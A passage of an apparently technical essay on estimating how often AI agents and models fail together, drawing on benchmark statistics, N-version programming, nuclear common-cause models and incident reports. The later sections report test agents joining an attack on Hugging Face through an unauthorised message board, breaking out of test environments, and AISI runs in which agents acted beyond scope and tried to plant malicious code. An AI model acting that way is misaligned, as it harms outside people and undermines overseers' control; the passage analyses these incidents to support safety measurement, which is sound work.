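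Mixing models from different companies might not have helped, because all the agents would still have read the same commentary. Ross and colleagues make this argument mathematically by separating influences shared by all agents from influences shared within a family of models, and mixing models weakens only the latter.

The experiment measured the size of the effect in a very simple market. Real markets have many assets, changing liquidity and traders who adapt, and Ross and colleagues note that these could strengthen or weaken the effect. The experiment ran each condition only three times and didn't test how the error changes with the number of traders. The commentary also included an instruction, so some agents may have obeyed it without being persuaded that the asset was overpriced.

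The comparison also doesn't separate the harm of misleading commentary from the harm of giving every agent the same commentary. Experimenters could add a condition in which they tell half the agents that the displayed value is too high and the other half that it is too low. If the agents' mistaken orders largely cancelled out, the pricing error would be much smaller, and the difference would measure how much of the original error came from giving every agent the same false information.

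## Comparing failures across different models

Some companies run several models side by side, for example to have one check another's work, but different models can still fail on the same task. To measure how often they do, an evaluator needs the covariance between the models' failure rates across tasks, which leaderboard averages don't include.

### The covariance of two different agents

Let q₁ and q₂ be the failure rates of two agents on the same task, so that q = 1 − θ for each. If their runs are independent once the task is fixed, both fail it with probability q₁q₂. Averaged over tasks, the chance of a joint failure is

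E[q₁q₂] = E[q₁]E[q₂] + Cov(q₁, q₂).

For two copies of one agent, the covariance is Var(θ), which can't be negative. For two different agents it can be.

Suppose half of a shop's tasks involve calculations and half involve its rules. Agents A and B each fail 18% of the calculation tasks and 2% of the rules tasks, while Agent C fails 2% of the calculation tasks and 18% of the rules tasks. All three would average 90% success on a leaderboard.

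| Pair | Covariance | Both fail | Both fail if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | +0.0064 | 1.64% | 1% |
| A and C | −0.0064 | 0.36% | 1% |

In general, two agents that each fail 10% of tasks could fail together on anything from none of the tasks to 10% of them.

To estimate the actual joint failure rate, the evaluator runs both agents on the same tasks, multiplies their observed failure rates on each task and averages the products. One run per agent and task is enough for an unbiased estimate, because chance events in one agent's run don't affect the other's. Anyone can therefore estimate joint failure from old benchmark results if the evaluators published them task by task.

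For m₁ copies of one agent and m₂ of another, the chance that all fail is E[q₁^m₁ q₂^m₂]. On Thinkingbox, GPT-6 Astra failed 147 of 507 tasks in all 20 runs, and Kimi-K3 failed 31. Twenty copies of each would therefore all fail on at most about 6% of shared tasks, and possibly on none, depending on how many of Kimi-K3's 31 tasks are among Astra's 147. In a large fleet with equal numbers of both, most copies fail when q₁ + q₂ exceeds 1. Measuring how often that happens requires matching the two models' success rates task by task, which can't be done from separate histograms.

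With three agents, even the covariances of all the pairs don't determine how often all three fail together. For example, suppose there are four tasks and each agent always fails two of them. If the agents fail tasks 1 and 2, 1 and 3, and 1 and 4 respectively, every pair fails together on one task in four, and all three fail together on task 1. If they instead fail tasks 1 and 2, 1 and 3, and 2 and 3, every pair still fails together on one task in four, but the three never all fail the same task.

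### From human programmers to coding agents

Software engineers studied this problem long before language models existed. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification, and the system uses the output most programs agree on. This works well only if the programs rarely fail on the same input.

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) defines the difficulty of an input as the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on it. If two programs are drawn independently from the same pool, the covariance of their failures equals the variance of this difficulty across inputs, as it does for two copies of one agent. Programs written by teams that never talk to each other therefore still have correlated failures, because some inputs are hard for everyone.

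*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether different versions of a program fail independently. Programmers at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor, and each version ran on a million random inputs. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) describes the individual versions as extremely reliable, but two or more failed on the same input far more often than independence would predict.

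Littlewood and Miller extended the theory to programs from two different pools, such as those written by teams that have to use different methods. The variance then becomes a covariance, which can be negative, as for agents A and C. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) applies the same formula to a model that writes code and a model that checks it. If both models' failure rates rise with the same underlying difficulty, the covariance can't be negative. Two agents can therefore fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent only if some tasks are hard for one and easy for the other.

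*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with 23 models in five scaffolds. Each model wrote the program once in each of three languages, for 69 attempts. The 48 programs that passed all 200 acceptance tests then ran on a million random inputs. Of those programs, 27 never failed, while the worst failed 10,469 times. There were 429 inputs on which at least two programs failed, compared with about 115 expected if failures had been independent.

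That ratio of 3.7 greatly understates how closely the programs fail together. The worst program alone accounts for about 85 of the 115 coincidences expected by chance, because it fails so often. The count of 429 also treats an input on which two programs fail the same as one on which twenty fail. The published totals almost exactly fit a simple pattern in which 18 of the 48 programs fail on the same 419 inputs and two others fail together on ten more.

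The effect is much clearer for a system that runs three randomly chosen programs and takes the majority output. If the programs failed independently, the system would average about 0.3 failures per million inputs. The actual average was 131, about 400 times as many but only a third of the average for a single program.

Ron and colleagues trace the most common fault to one geometry problem, deciding whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculate the circle that passes through all three points, but for some triangles a smaller circle contains them. The mistake appears in programs from several agents and in all three languages. Of the 210 pairs in which both programs failed at least once, 121 failed on exactly the same inputs, and in 87 of those 121 the two programs came from different agents.

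The results cover one specification, with one program per combination, so they don't show whether a second attempt by the same agent would contain the same fault. Some failures come from an ambiguity in the specification. Two ways of comparing an angle are equivalent in exact arithmetic but give different results under the program's rounding rule, and the reference program accepts only one of them.

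### Agreement and chance

Comparisons of models often report the percentage of tasks on which two models agree, which can be misleading. If two agents fail independently and each is right on 95% of tasks, both are right on 90.25% and both are wrong on 0.25%. They therefore have the same right-or-wrong result on 90.5% of tasks without sharing any weakness.

Each model's average failure rate and how often the two models agree are enough to calculate how often both fail. As with two copies of one agent, the probability that both fail is the average of their two failure rates minus half the share of tasks on which only one fails.

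If two agents each fail 5% of tasks independently, they agree on 90.5% of tasks and both fail on 0.25%. If they instead agreed on 97%, which looks only slightly higher, they would both fail on 3.5% (0.05 − 0.03/2). That is 14 times the rate for independent agents.

Chance-adjusted measures make this difference visible. Error consistency, which Geirhos and colleagues devised in 2020 to compare image classifiers with people, is

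(observed agreement − agreement expected by chance)/(1 − agreement expected by chance).

The error consistency of the two agents is (0.97 − 0.905)/0.095 = 0.68. When both agents have the same average success rate, error consistency equals the failure correlation ρ.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) criticizes error consistency for treating two different wrong answers as agreement. The paper's measure, CAPA, counts agreement only when two models choose the same option on a multiple-choice question. It also uses the probability each model gives to every option and adjusts for the agreement expected from independent models with the same accuracy.

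CAPA is a better measure of similarity, but it no longer determines how often both models fail. Suppose two models each answer half of a set of four-option questions correctly. If they miss the same half and pick their wrong answers at random, CAPA is 0.5 and both fail on 50% of questions. If they still each answer half correctly but both fail on a third of the questions, always giving the same wrong answer on those, CAPA is also 0.5.

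*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models give the same wrong answer to questions that both got wrong. Across 71 models on one leaderboard, the average was 60%, compared with 33% for random choices among the three wrong options. Across 349 models on another leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices.

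These percentages don't measure how often both models fail. Two models that almost never fail together could still give the same wrong answer whenever they do. In one extreme case, models from Google and the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both missed. Their joint failure rate, the share of all questions that both missed, was about 22%.

### Accuracy and shared errors

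Both 2025 studies found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. CAPA rose with accuracy on both benchmarks. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models also gave the same wrong answers more often, even after allowing for shared developers and, where they had the data, shared architectures.

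The questions themselves may explain part of the second result. Accurate models mostly miss questions that have a very tempting wrong option or an error in the answer key, and any two models are likely to choose the same wrong answer on those questions.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, later tested much newer language models by asking them to judge which of two responses was better. There are only two possible verdicts, so two judges that are both wrong always give the same wrong answer. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91–93% of 400 comparisons, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. For five small open-weight models with an average accuracy of 66%, the correlation was 0.20.

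The three frontier judges also made errors together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. This ratio is hard to compare between models because its maximum depends on their failure rates. It can reach 12.5 for two judges that are each wrong 8% of the time, but only 2.9 for two that are each wrong 34% of the time.

A low failure rate can outweigh a high correlation, as with GPT-5 on GAIA. The next table gives estimates of joint failure based on the average accuracies and correlations in Hossain and colleagues. The frontier group includes all six of their frontier judges.

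| Pair of judges | Error correlation | Both wrong if independent | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two open-weight | 0.20 | 12% | 16% |
| Two frontier | 0.44 | 1.2% | 5.5% |
| One of each | 0.07 | 3.7% | 4.8% |

The frontier pair has by far the highest correlation, but its judges are wrong together only about a third as often as those in the open-weight pair. The mixed pair's errors are almost uncorrelated, yet it does only slightly better than the frontier pair because the open-weight judge is wrong so often. These are estimates from averages, so the small difference between the last two rows may not be real.

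Frontier judges from different companies had about the same correlation (0.42) as judges from Google alone (0.40). Adjusting for how difficult the comparisons were for the open-weight judges hardly changed the frontier correlation, so general difficulty is unlikely to explain it. Hossain and colleagues don't identify the cause.

The average correlation across all pairs of models can also hide a group that fails together. When Hossain and colleagues concentrated errors in a subgroup of judges, the average correlation could fall even as majority decisions became less reliable. Evaluators of a fleet that mixes different models should therefore check the correlation for each pair and count how often most of the models fail at once.

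One study of code seems to contradict the trend. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models write programs for 224 contest problems. If two programs independently fail F₁ and F₂ of a problem's T tests, they should share F₁F₂/T failures on average. The study's score for a pair is the actual number of shared failures minus this expected number, divided by the standard deviation. The average score was 2.04, but stronger models had lower scores when paired with other models than weaker ones did. The least similar pair, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored 0.80, while a pair of weaker models scored 2.40.

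The two findings may be compatible. Nogueira and colleagues compared strong models with all the others, most of them weaker, and Hossain and colleagues also found little correlation between strong and weak judges. Goel and colleagues' finding concerns models of similar accuracy. The code study also used mostly older models, so it can't show whether today's best coding models fail on the same tests.

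The study's score also depends on the number of tests, T. Two programs with identical failures score √(T − 1). The study averaged ten ordinary tests and 20.6 edge-case tests per problem, which give scores of 3 and about 4.4 for such programs. The average score rose from 2.04 on ordinary tests to 3.39 on edge cases, but much of that rise may come from the larger number of tests. Dividing by √(T − 1) gives a correlation, which is comparable between test suites.

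### Correlations between numerical errors

Some studies correlate the size of errors instead of counting failures. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o and models from Anthropic and Google forecast 568 events with yes-or-no outcomes. The correlations between their errors (the forecast probability minus the outcome, 1 or 0) were 0.74 to 0.82. But subtracting the same outcome from every model's forecast can make the errors correlate. For example, two forecasters who always answer 50% have perfectly correlated errors, although neither has made a distinctive mistake. The study also notes signs that some of the answers were in the models' training data. These correlations therefore can't be compared with correlations between right-or-wrong results, such as the 0.65 that *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) found for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 on everyday calculations.

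The same caution applies to some measurements from the reinsurer Munich RE, which could face claims on many policies at once if insured models failed together. In *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Sarna and Lin (2025) trained several kinds of model to predict Californian house prices. Every pair had positively correlated errors, and the errors of three kinds were strongly correlated with one another. Part of this correlation must come from price variation that none of the models could predict from the data.

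For classification, one study marked answers as right or wrong and compared models using a coefficient called φ_K. Language models fine-tuned for the study to classify financial news had more widespread correlations than a mixed set of image classifiers. However, φ_K runs from 0 to 1, so it can't distinguish models that fail on the same cases from models that fail on opposite ones. An evaluator needs the ordinary correlation to detect a negative covariance.

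Li and colleagues at Munich RE also define a correlation between the average errors of two models built on the same foundation model but tested on different tasks. This correlation corresponds to a common shock rather than a shared task.

### Predicting shared errors from ordinary text

Comparing two models task by task requires a benchmark that resembles the fleet's work. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) tested whether unrelated text could predict which models err together. They had 38 models answer each of the 100 open-ended prompts from the Artificial Hivemind study 50 times. For each pair of models, they measured how much less space two answers took when compressed together rather than separately. A large difference means the answers share patterns. They removed the part of this difference that shuffled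 versions of the same answers could predict, because that part reflects only which characters occur, not their order.

The models then answered questions from ten benchmarks, five times each. For a pair of models, Tieman and Markou calculated how often both gave the same wrong answer in cases where at least one was wrong. They adjusted this for chance, using the other 36 models to estimate how likely each wrong answer was rather than treating all wrong answers as equally likely.

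Pairs of models whose text differed more shared fewer errors. With accuracy and similarity of meaning held fixed, the rank correlation between text difference and shared errors averaged −0.216 (95% interval −0.309 to −0.122) and was negative on all ten benchmarks. The chance-adjusted measure of shared errors was 0.167 for the least different pairs and 0.086 for the most different. Similarity of meaning alone barely predicted shared errors.

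A rank correlation of −0.216 accounts for only about 5% of the remaining variation, so the method might help a company choose which pairs to test but can't replace the test. Tieman and Markou acknowledge that their outcome doesn't separate failing on the same question from choosing the same wrong answer. Two models that fail on exactly the same questions but always give different wrong answers would have no shared errors by this measure. The models also worked without tools, and Tieman and Markou leave agents to future work.

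### The same task or the same wrong answer

Whether identical wrong answers matter depends on how the company uses the agents. Suppose two agents each fail on 10% of tasks, both fail on 5%, and their wrong answers match in 60% of these shared failures. If a program can recognise a correct result and accepts it from either agent, the company gets no correct result on 5% of tasks, whether or not the wrong answers match. If the company instead compares the two answers and sends every disagreement to its staff, it accepts a wrong answer only on the 3% of tasks where both agents give the same one. Staff receive another 12% of tasks, on which one agent is wrong or both are wrong in different ways.

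| Use of the agents | Harmful event | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| A check accepts any correct result | All agents fail | Tasks that every agent fails |
| Staff review disagreements | All agents give the same wrong answer | Tasks with identical wrong answers |
| The most common answer wins | A wrong answer gets the most votes | The largest group with the same wrong answer |
| Each agent serves its own customer | More failures than staff can correct | The share of agents that fail |
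| All agents trade in one market | Errors push the price the same way | The direction and size of errors |

The voting rule also affects how much voting helps. Nogueira and colleagues simulated votes among five programs and counted a test as passed only if at least three of them passed it. Two correct programs would therefore lose to three wrong ones even if the wrong ones all gave different outputs, which would make the correct output the most common. Voting achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed in mixed groups, and 24% when all five programs came from the same model. The same-model groups still solved more problems, 94% compared with 91% for mixed groups, so the percentage of possible improvement doesn't show which group fails less often.

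Benchmarks for agents that carry out whole tasks usually publish only whether each run passed, which is enough to calculate joint failure. To find out whether two agents also made the same mistake, such as refunding the same wrong amount, the evaluator has to save the state of the database after each run and compare the saved states.

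## Inferring failure correlation from incident records

A company that already runs a fleet of copies can estimate their failure correlation from its own logs, which cover real tasks and any outages and updates that occurred. Public incident reports are a much weaker basis for this estimate because they rarely include the number of copies that could have failed.

### Comparing daily counts with the binomial variance

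Suppose each of m copies does one job per period, such as a day. The operator can then estimate ρ in five steps:

1. Count the copies that failed in each period.
2. Divide the mean count by m to get the failure rate, f.
3. Calculate mf(1 − f). This is the binomial variance, which the counts would have if all copies failed independently at the rate f.
4. Calculate the actual variance of the counts, S².
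5. Solve S² = mf(1 − f)(1 + (m − 1)ρ) for ρ, which gives

ρ = (S²/(mf(1 − f)) − 1)/(m − 1).

For example, an operator observes 500 copies for 200 days and counts an average of 5 failures a day, a rate of 1% per copy per day. If copies failed independently, the variance of the daily count would be 500 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 4.95. If the observed variance is 30, it is 6.06 times the binomial value, and the failure correlation ρ is 5.06/499, or about 0.01.

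That result can't be due to chance. If failures were independent, the variance over 200 days would lie between about 3.9 and 6.0 in 95% of cases. Even a correlation of ρ = 0.001 would raise it to 7.4, which the operator would probably notice.

The estimate also depends on where one period ends and the next begins. An outage that makes 76 copies fail on one day has a large effect on the variance. If the same outage runs past midnight and is logged as 38 failures on each of two days, the estimate of ρ falls by more than half. An operator should therefore choose periods longer than a typical outage or repeat the calculation with different starting times.

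### One bad day or forty bad Mondays

Two fleets with very different problems can both have ρ = 0.01. In the first, failures are independent on 199 of the 200 days, and a faulty update makes 76 copies fail on the remaining day. In the second, an average of 15 copies fail on Mondays and 2.5 on each of the other four working days. Both fleets average 5 failures a day, with a variance of about 30.

| Fleet of 500 copies | Variance | ρ | Busiest day in 200 | Days with more than 50 failures |
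|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | 4.95 | 0 | about 12 | none |
| Bad Mondays | 30 | 0.01 | about 24 | none |
| One bad day | 30 | 0.01 | 76 | 1 |

A company whose staff can correct 50 errors a day could handle the fleet with bad Mondays all year, but not the other fleet's one bad day. The operator should therefore publish the number of days with each count of failures alongside ρ. A quick check is to recalculate without the day with the most failures. This lowers the variance to about 4.6 and removes the correlation for the fleet with one bad day, but only lowers the variance to about 28 for the fleet with bad Mondays.

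Fitting a standard curve to the mean and ρ would hide the difference. A beta distribution with these values implies that 76 or more copies fail on fewer than one day in a million, but the log contains such a day.

The log is also weak evidence about how often bad days occur. If days are independent, one bad day in 200 is consistent with a true frequency anywhere from once in 36 days to once in 7,900 (95% confidence interval). The log also doesn't set an upper limit on how many copies might fail on the next bad day.

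### Changes in workload and in the mix of tasks

Mondays can have more failures for reasons unrelated to the agent. If customers send 1,500 jobs on Mondays and 250 on each other day, and every job has an independent 1% chance of failing, the company will see an average of 15 failures on Mondays and 2.5 on other days. The test then gives a correlation of 0.01, even though the copies fail independently.

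To correct for this, the operator compares each day's failures, N, with the number expected from that day's jobs, J. The sum of

(N − Jf)²/(Jf(1 − f))

over 200 days should be about 199 if jobs fail independently at a constant rate. With the workload of 1,500 and 250 jobs, it is. If the company instead had 500 jobs every day and the same failure counts, the sum would be about 1,200, and the workload could not explain the variation.

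A changing mix of tasks can have the same effect. Suppose there are 500 jobs every day. Monday's jobs are refunds, which fail 3% of the time, and the other days' jobs are order queries, which fail 0.5% of the time. This again gives averages of 15 failures on Mondays and 2.5 on other days. The operator can calculate the expected failures for each kind of task and add them up.

This correction can hide real joint failures if the categories are too narrow. If a bank makes "questions about yesterday's rate change" a separate category, and the agent gets nearly all of them wrong on the only day they arrive, the expected number of failures for that day will match the actual number. The test will then show no correlation, although hundreds of copies failed for the same reason. Taking each category's failure rate from other days avoids this, but a category that appears on only one day needs a separate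 investigation.

Whether to correct the counts depends on their purpose. The company needs the uncorrected counts to decide how many staff to have on Mondays, and the corrected ones to find out whether the copies share a weakness or a faulty tool.

Logs can also understate the correlation. If the logging service depends on the same network as the agents, a network outage that stops every copy may go unrecorded. And if all copies give the same wrong answer and no one notices the error, the log will show only successes.

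### Common-cause failure models from nuclear engineering

Nuclear plants have backup pumps, valves and generators, and safety engineers have long had to estimate how often a single cause disables several of them at once. They call this a common-cause failure. Their models start from individual failure events rather than daily totals, so the engineers can separate several failures with one cause from unrelated failures on the same day.

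The simplest model, the beta-factor model, divides failures into those that affect one component and those that affect the whole group. β is the share of a component's failures that affect the whole group. If a copy of an agent fails on 1% of days and β = 0.01, the whole fleet fails together on one day in 10,000. When failures are rare, β is almost equal to the failure correlation ρ.

The model cannot represent an event that affects only part of the fleet. For the fleet with one bad day, where ρ = 0.01, it would predict 500 failures once in 10,000 days, but the log records 76 failures on one day in 200.

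The alpha-factor model allows for partial failures. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model*, define α_k as the probability that a failure event disables exactly k of the m components in a group:

α_k = n_k / (n₁ + n₂ + … + n_m),

where n_k is the number of events in which k components failed from the same cause.

In the fleet with one bad day, about 5 of the 76 failures would have happened anyway, so the update caused about 71. The log therefore contains 930 events: 929 single failures and one event with 71 failures. α₇₁ is 1/930, or 0.1%, although that one event accounts for 7% of all failures. Multiplying α₇₁ by the 4.65 events per day gives 0.005, or one such day in 200.

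For this calculation, the records must include the size of the group, the number of components that failed in each event, a judgement about whether they failed from the same cause, and a count of all single failures. Single failures are easy to neglect because they seem unimportant, but the denominator is wrong without them.

Good records also show that the beta-factor model's assumption that a common-cause failure disables the whole group usually doesn't hold. Idaho National Laboratory maintains a database of common-cause failures for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Ma and colleagues' counts from it add up to 405 events between 1997 and 2020, of which 69 were complete failures of a group.

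Common-cause failures at the plants have become much rarer, from 164 events in 1997–2001 to 13 in the four years 2017–2020. Ma and colleagues warn that this makes the alpha factors increasingly hard to estimate, and they already use 15 years of data. A company that changes its agent's model several times a year can't do the same, because most of the data would describe agents it no longer uses.

A newer version of the model estimates separate alpha factors for five groups of causes: the component itself, design, environment, human action and everything else. For one failure mode of motor-driven pumps, 1.07% of all failure events disabled exactly two pumps, compared with 3.47% of events with an environmental cause. Before data on particular components were included, the environmental alpha factors were generally two to three times the overall ones, while those for faults inside a component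 were about half the overall ones.

An operator of agents could sort failures in a similar way, into random errors within a run, weaknesses of the model, faulty tools or data, and staff mistakes such as a bad update. Faulty tools and bad updates seem likely to have the highest alpha factors, but operators can't reuse the values estimated for pumps. A system of 500 copies would also have 500 alpha factors to estimate, so it is more practical to use a few ranges, such as one copy failing, 2 to 50 copies failing, and more than 50 failing.

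In nuclear engineering, Ma and colleagues distinguish redundant software that fails for the same reason from a single digital system whose failure disables many components. They recommend modeling the second kind directly as a dependency instead of estimating an alpha factor for it. In a fleet of agents, a rule that every copy misreads is the first kind of failure, and an outage of the order database is the second. The operator can treat the outage as a common shock with its own frequency and failure rate.

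They also expect estimates from a single reactor unit to overstate the coupling between different units at the same site. Similarly, a ρ estimated from one company's fleet will probably be too high for copies at different companies, which may share a model but not instructions, tools or data.

### Why public reports overstate large clusters

People outside the company have to rely on published reports, and a large failure is more likely to be reported than a small one. Suppose each failed copy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to a public report. The 929 single failures in the example would then lead to about 0.93 reports on average, and the event with 71 failures would have a 6.9% chance of leading to at least one.

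Over many such fleets, large events would make up about 7% of the incidents in the public record, compared with 0.1% of actual failure events. An estimate of α₇₁ from that record would be more than 60 times too high. The true bias may be even greater, because a journalist is more likely to write about one failure of 71 copies than about 71 separate ones. But companies may also have more reason to hide a large failure, which would reduce the bias, and readers have no general way to tell how far the two effects cancel.

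If everyone had to report every event that affected more than a certain number of copies, such as 50, the record of those events would be complete. Readers could then calculate how often such events happen if they also knew how many fleets were operating and for how long.

One large incident can also lead to the disclosure of earlier, smaller ones. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI had missed several signs that its models were breaking out of test environments before the July attack on Hugging Face. The public learned of these signs from a technical report OpenAI published in late August. A chart of incidents by publication date would show a burst in August, but the events were spread over a longer period.

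Similarly, on 4 August two independent testers disclosed further cases involving models from OpenAI and Anthropic, as Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports. The shared disclosure date is not evidence that the models failed on the same day.

Counting incidents is also difficult because several reports can describe one event, and one report can describe several. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI later described incidents involving the UK AI Security Institute and Irregular, a company that tests AI models, as separate from its own. Merging them would have produced one large cluster instead of three smaller incidents. Separate incidents can still share a cause. When one tester runs models from several developers in the same environment, a mistake in that environment can affect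 all the models, and the resulting incidents are weak evidence about whether the models share a weakness.

### About 700 agents on one message board

About 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI test agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, and its records are unusually detailed. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reviewed about 1,300 transcripts during six days at OpenAI. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, which both study risks from AI. The three researchers found that the 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board.

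The share of agents that failed depends on which agents count as exposed:

- OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. If there were at least 20,000, no more than about 3.5% of them took part.
- About 58% of the 1,200 agents that used the board took part.
- Of 533 agents that were active on the board during the attack and had been there for at least four hours before it began, more than 90% took part.

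The first figure is closest to the chance that a newly launched agent would join an attack. The last is closest to the chance that an agent would join once it was in contact with attacking agents. A database entry that recorded only "700 agents" would not be enough to estimate either chance.

None of these shares is a correlation. If 1,200 agents each had an independent 58% chance of joining, about 700 would still join. Estimating ρ requires data from other occasions when the same agents could have done the same thing, to check whether the number that did varies more than it would if they acted independently.

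It is also unclear how much the agents failed together because they were alike and how much because they influenced one another. Several findings suggest a common cause. About 95% of the agents involved were instances of one internal research model, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, as are an estimated 30–40% of the benchmark's targets. OpenAI researchers also told Wijk and colleagues that these models had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May.

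An impossible task was probably not enough by itself. If such tasks were spread evenly over 20,000 agents, at least 6,000 agents would have had one, but only about 1,200 used the board. (Some of the others may simply have run out of time before finding it.)

Other findings suggest that the agents influenced each other. On 11 July, after one agent posted a promising result, participation among agents on the board rose from about 20% to more than 90%. One coordinating agent issued about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to it.

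The agents' shared mistake about the scoring fits both explanations. They believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them for using the wrong method, but OpenAI used no such scorer. The belief came from a published paper on the benchmark. Many of the agents could have misread the paper in the same way, but they also repeated the belief to one another on the board.

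The transcripts can't separate the two explanations, because OpenAI selected them by searching for signs of the intrusion or for use of the board. Hardly any come from agents that had the same model and an impossible task but no contact with the others. Experimenters could make that comparison by giving agents solvable or impossible tasks, each with and without a message board. If agents with impossible tasks misbehaved equally often with and without the board, contact would not be the cause.

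Wang and colleagues' small reconstruction of the incident is a first step, but it tested whether agents would start communicating, not whether communication made them join an attack.

The same records contain two other joint failures. On 4 July, the agents' own traffic took down a package repository they all used, so a fleet can create its own common shock. In the early hours of 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at the same time, including all eleven that the investigators had identified as the main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably stopped them. An operator who counted every unfinished run as a failure would group these agents with those that failed for other reasons.

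These rates don't carry over to agents in ordinary use. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the models as running under reduced safeguards, and a heading in the *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) states that OpenAI's production guardrails would have detected the incident as unsafe. That is OpenAI's own assessment, and Wijk and colleagues did not examine the safeguards.

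### Ten of 122 test runs

The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) *Incident Report* (2026) describes a smaller incident but gives better data on the total number of runs. AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations on the internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but a human maintainer rejected it. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

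A reader who divided 19 by 122 would get 16%, but that isn't the share of runs that failed, because most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent. The correct share is 10 in 122, or 8%. Even this average conceals large differences between models:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
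| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The Mythos 5 runs were not fully independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, with instructions for using accounts and files it had left behind, and later agents found and used them. The 95% confidence interval would be about 10% to 36% if the runs were independent, but if most of the nine runs go back to that agent, they are closer to one event than to nine, and the true uncertainty is much greater.

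A number of runs also shared a trigger, a mistake in the prompt that led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge without going beyond its assigned scope. AISI notes that this doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because some agents acted the same way with correct instructions.

To separate the effects, a reader would need to know when each of the 43 Mythos runs started, whether its prompt contained the mistake, and whether the agent found anything left by an earlier agent. If agents that found such material failed much more often, even with correct prompts, that would suggest failures spread between agents. If the failure rate was high only among agents with the faulty prompt, the setup would be the main common factor.

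AISI had also switched off the developers' filters against misuse and given the agents open internet access. These conditions applied to all the runs, so they can't explain why only some failed, but they may have made failure more likely in every run. AISI is now checking its past evaluations for similar behaviour it may have missed. Any cases it finds will increase the number of known incidents without any change in how often agents fail.

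### Fields for an incident report

A report needs six facts before anyone can use it to estimate joint failure. The table applies them to the two incidents.

| Field | Hugging Face incident | AISI tests |
|---|---|---|
| Copies exposed | Tens of thousands launched; about 1,200 on the board | 122 runs |
| Copies failed | About 700 in the attack | 10 runs |
| Times | Board from 8 July; attack mainly on 11 July | 25–28 July |
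| Version | Internal research model (about 95%) and GPT-5.6 Sol | Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Shared trigger | Impossible tasks | Faulty prompts in some runs |
| Contact between copies | Yes, through the message board | Yes, through material left online |

Totals are enough for the first two fields, but the other four are much more useful when recorded for each copy. With a start time and a failure time for every copy, a reader can distinguish an outage, in which most failures begin within minutes, from a behaviour that spreads over hours. The times alone don't prove that copies passed the behaviour to each other, since a faulty update can also reach copies gradually, so the incident report should include which copies communicated and when.

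The version listed in an incident report should cover the agent's instructions and tools as well as its model. The report should also include how many copies encountered the trigger without failing. If 100 copies received a faulty prompt and 80 failed, the prompt looks like the cause, unless 80 out of 100 copies with a correct prompt also failed.

Current requirements fall well short of this. California's 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, provides for critical safety incident reports that include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. As enacted, it doesn't require reports to include how many copies were exposed or how many failed.

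More detailed proposals mainly try to explain why an agent misbehaved. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists questions METR wants investigators to answer, including which models were involved, which safeguards were active, whether instances colluded and whether training caused the behaviour. The answers would fill the version and contact fields and part of the trigger field. The seven questions OpenAI agreed on with Wijk and colleagues also cover the models, the instructions and collaboration between agents. None of the seven covers how many agents were running, and OpenAI withheld some figures about the launch as confidential.

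Even a complete set of incident reports would leave out the days without failures. An operator who wants others to be able to estimate ρ should also publish, for each month, the number of copies in use and the number of days on which no copies failed, one copy failed, two copies failed, and so on. For the fleet of 500 copies, these counts would add a line or two to a monthly report, and they would include the single failures that never become incidents.
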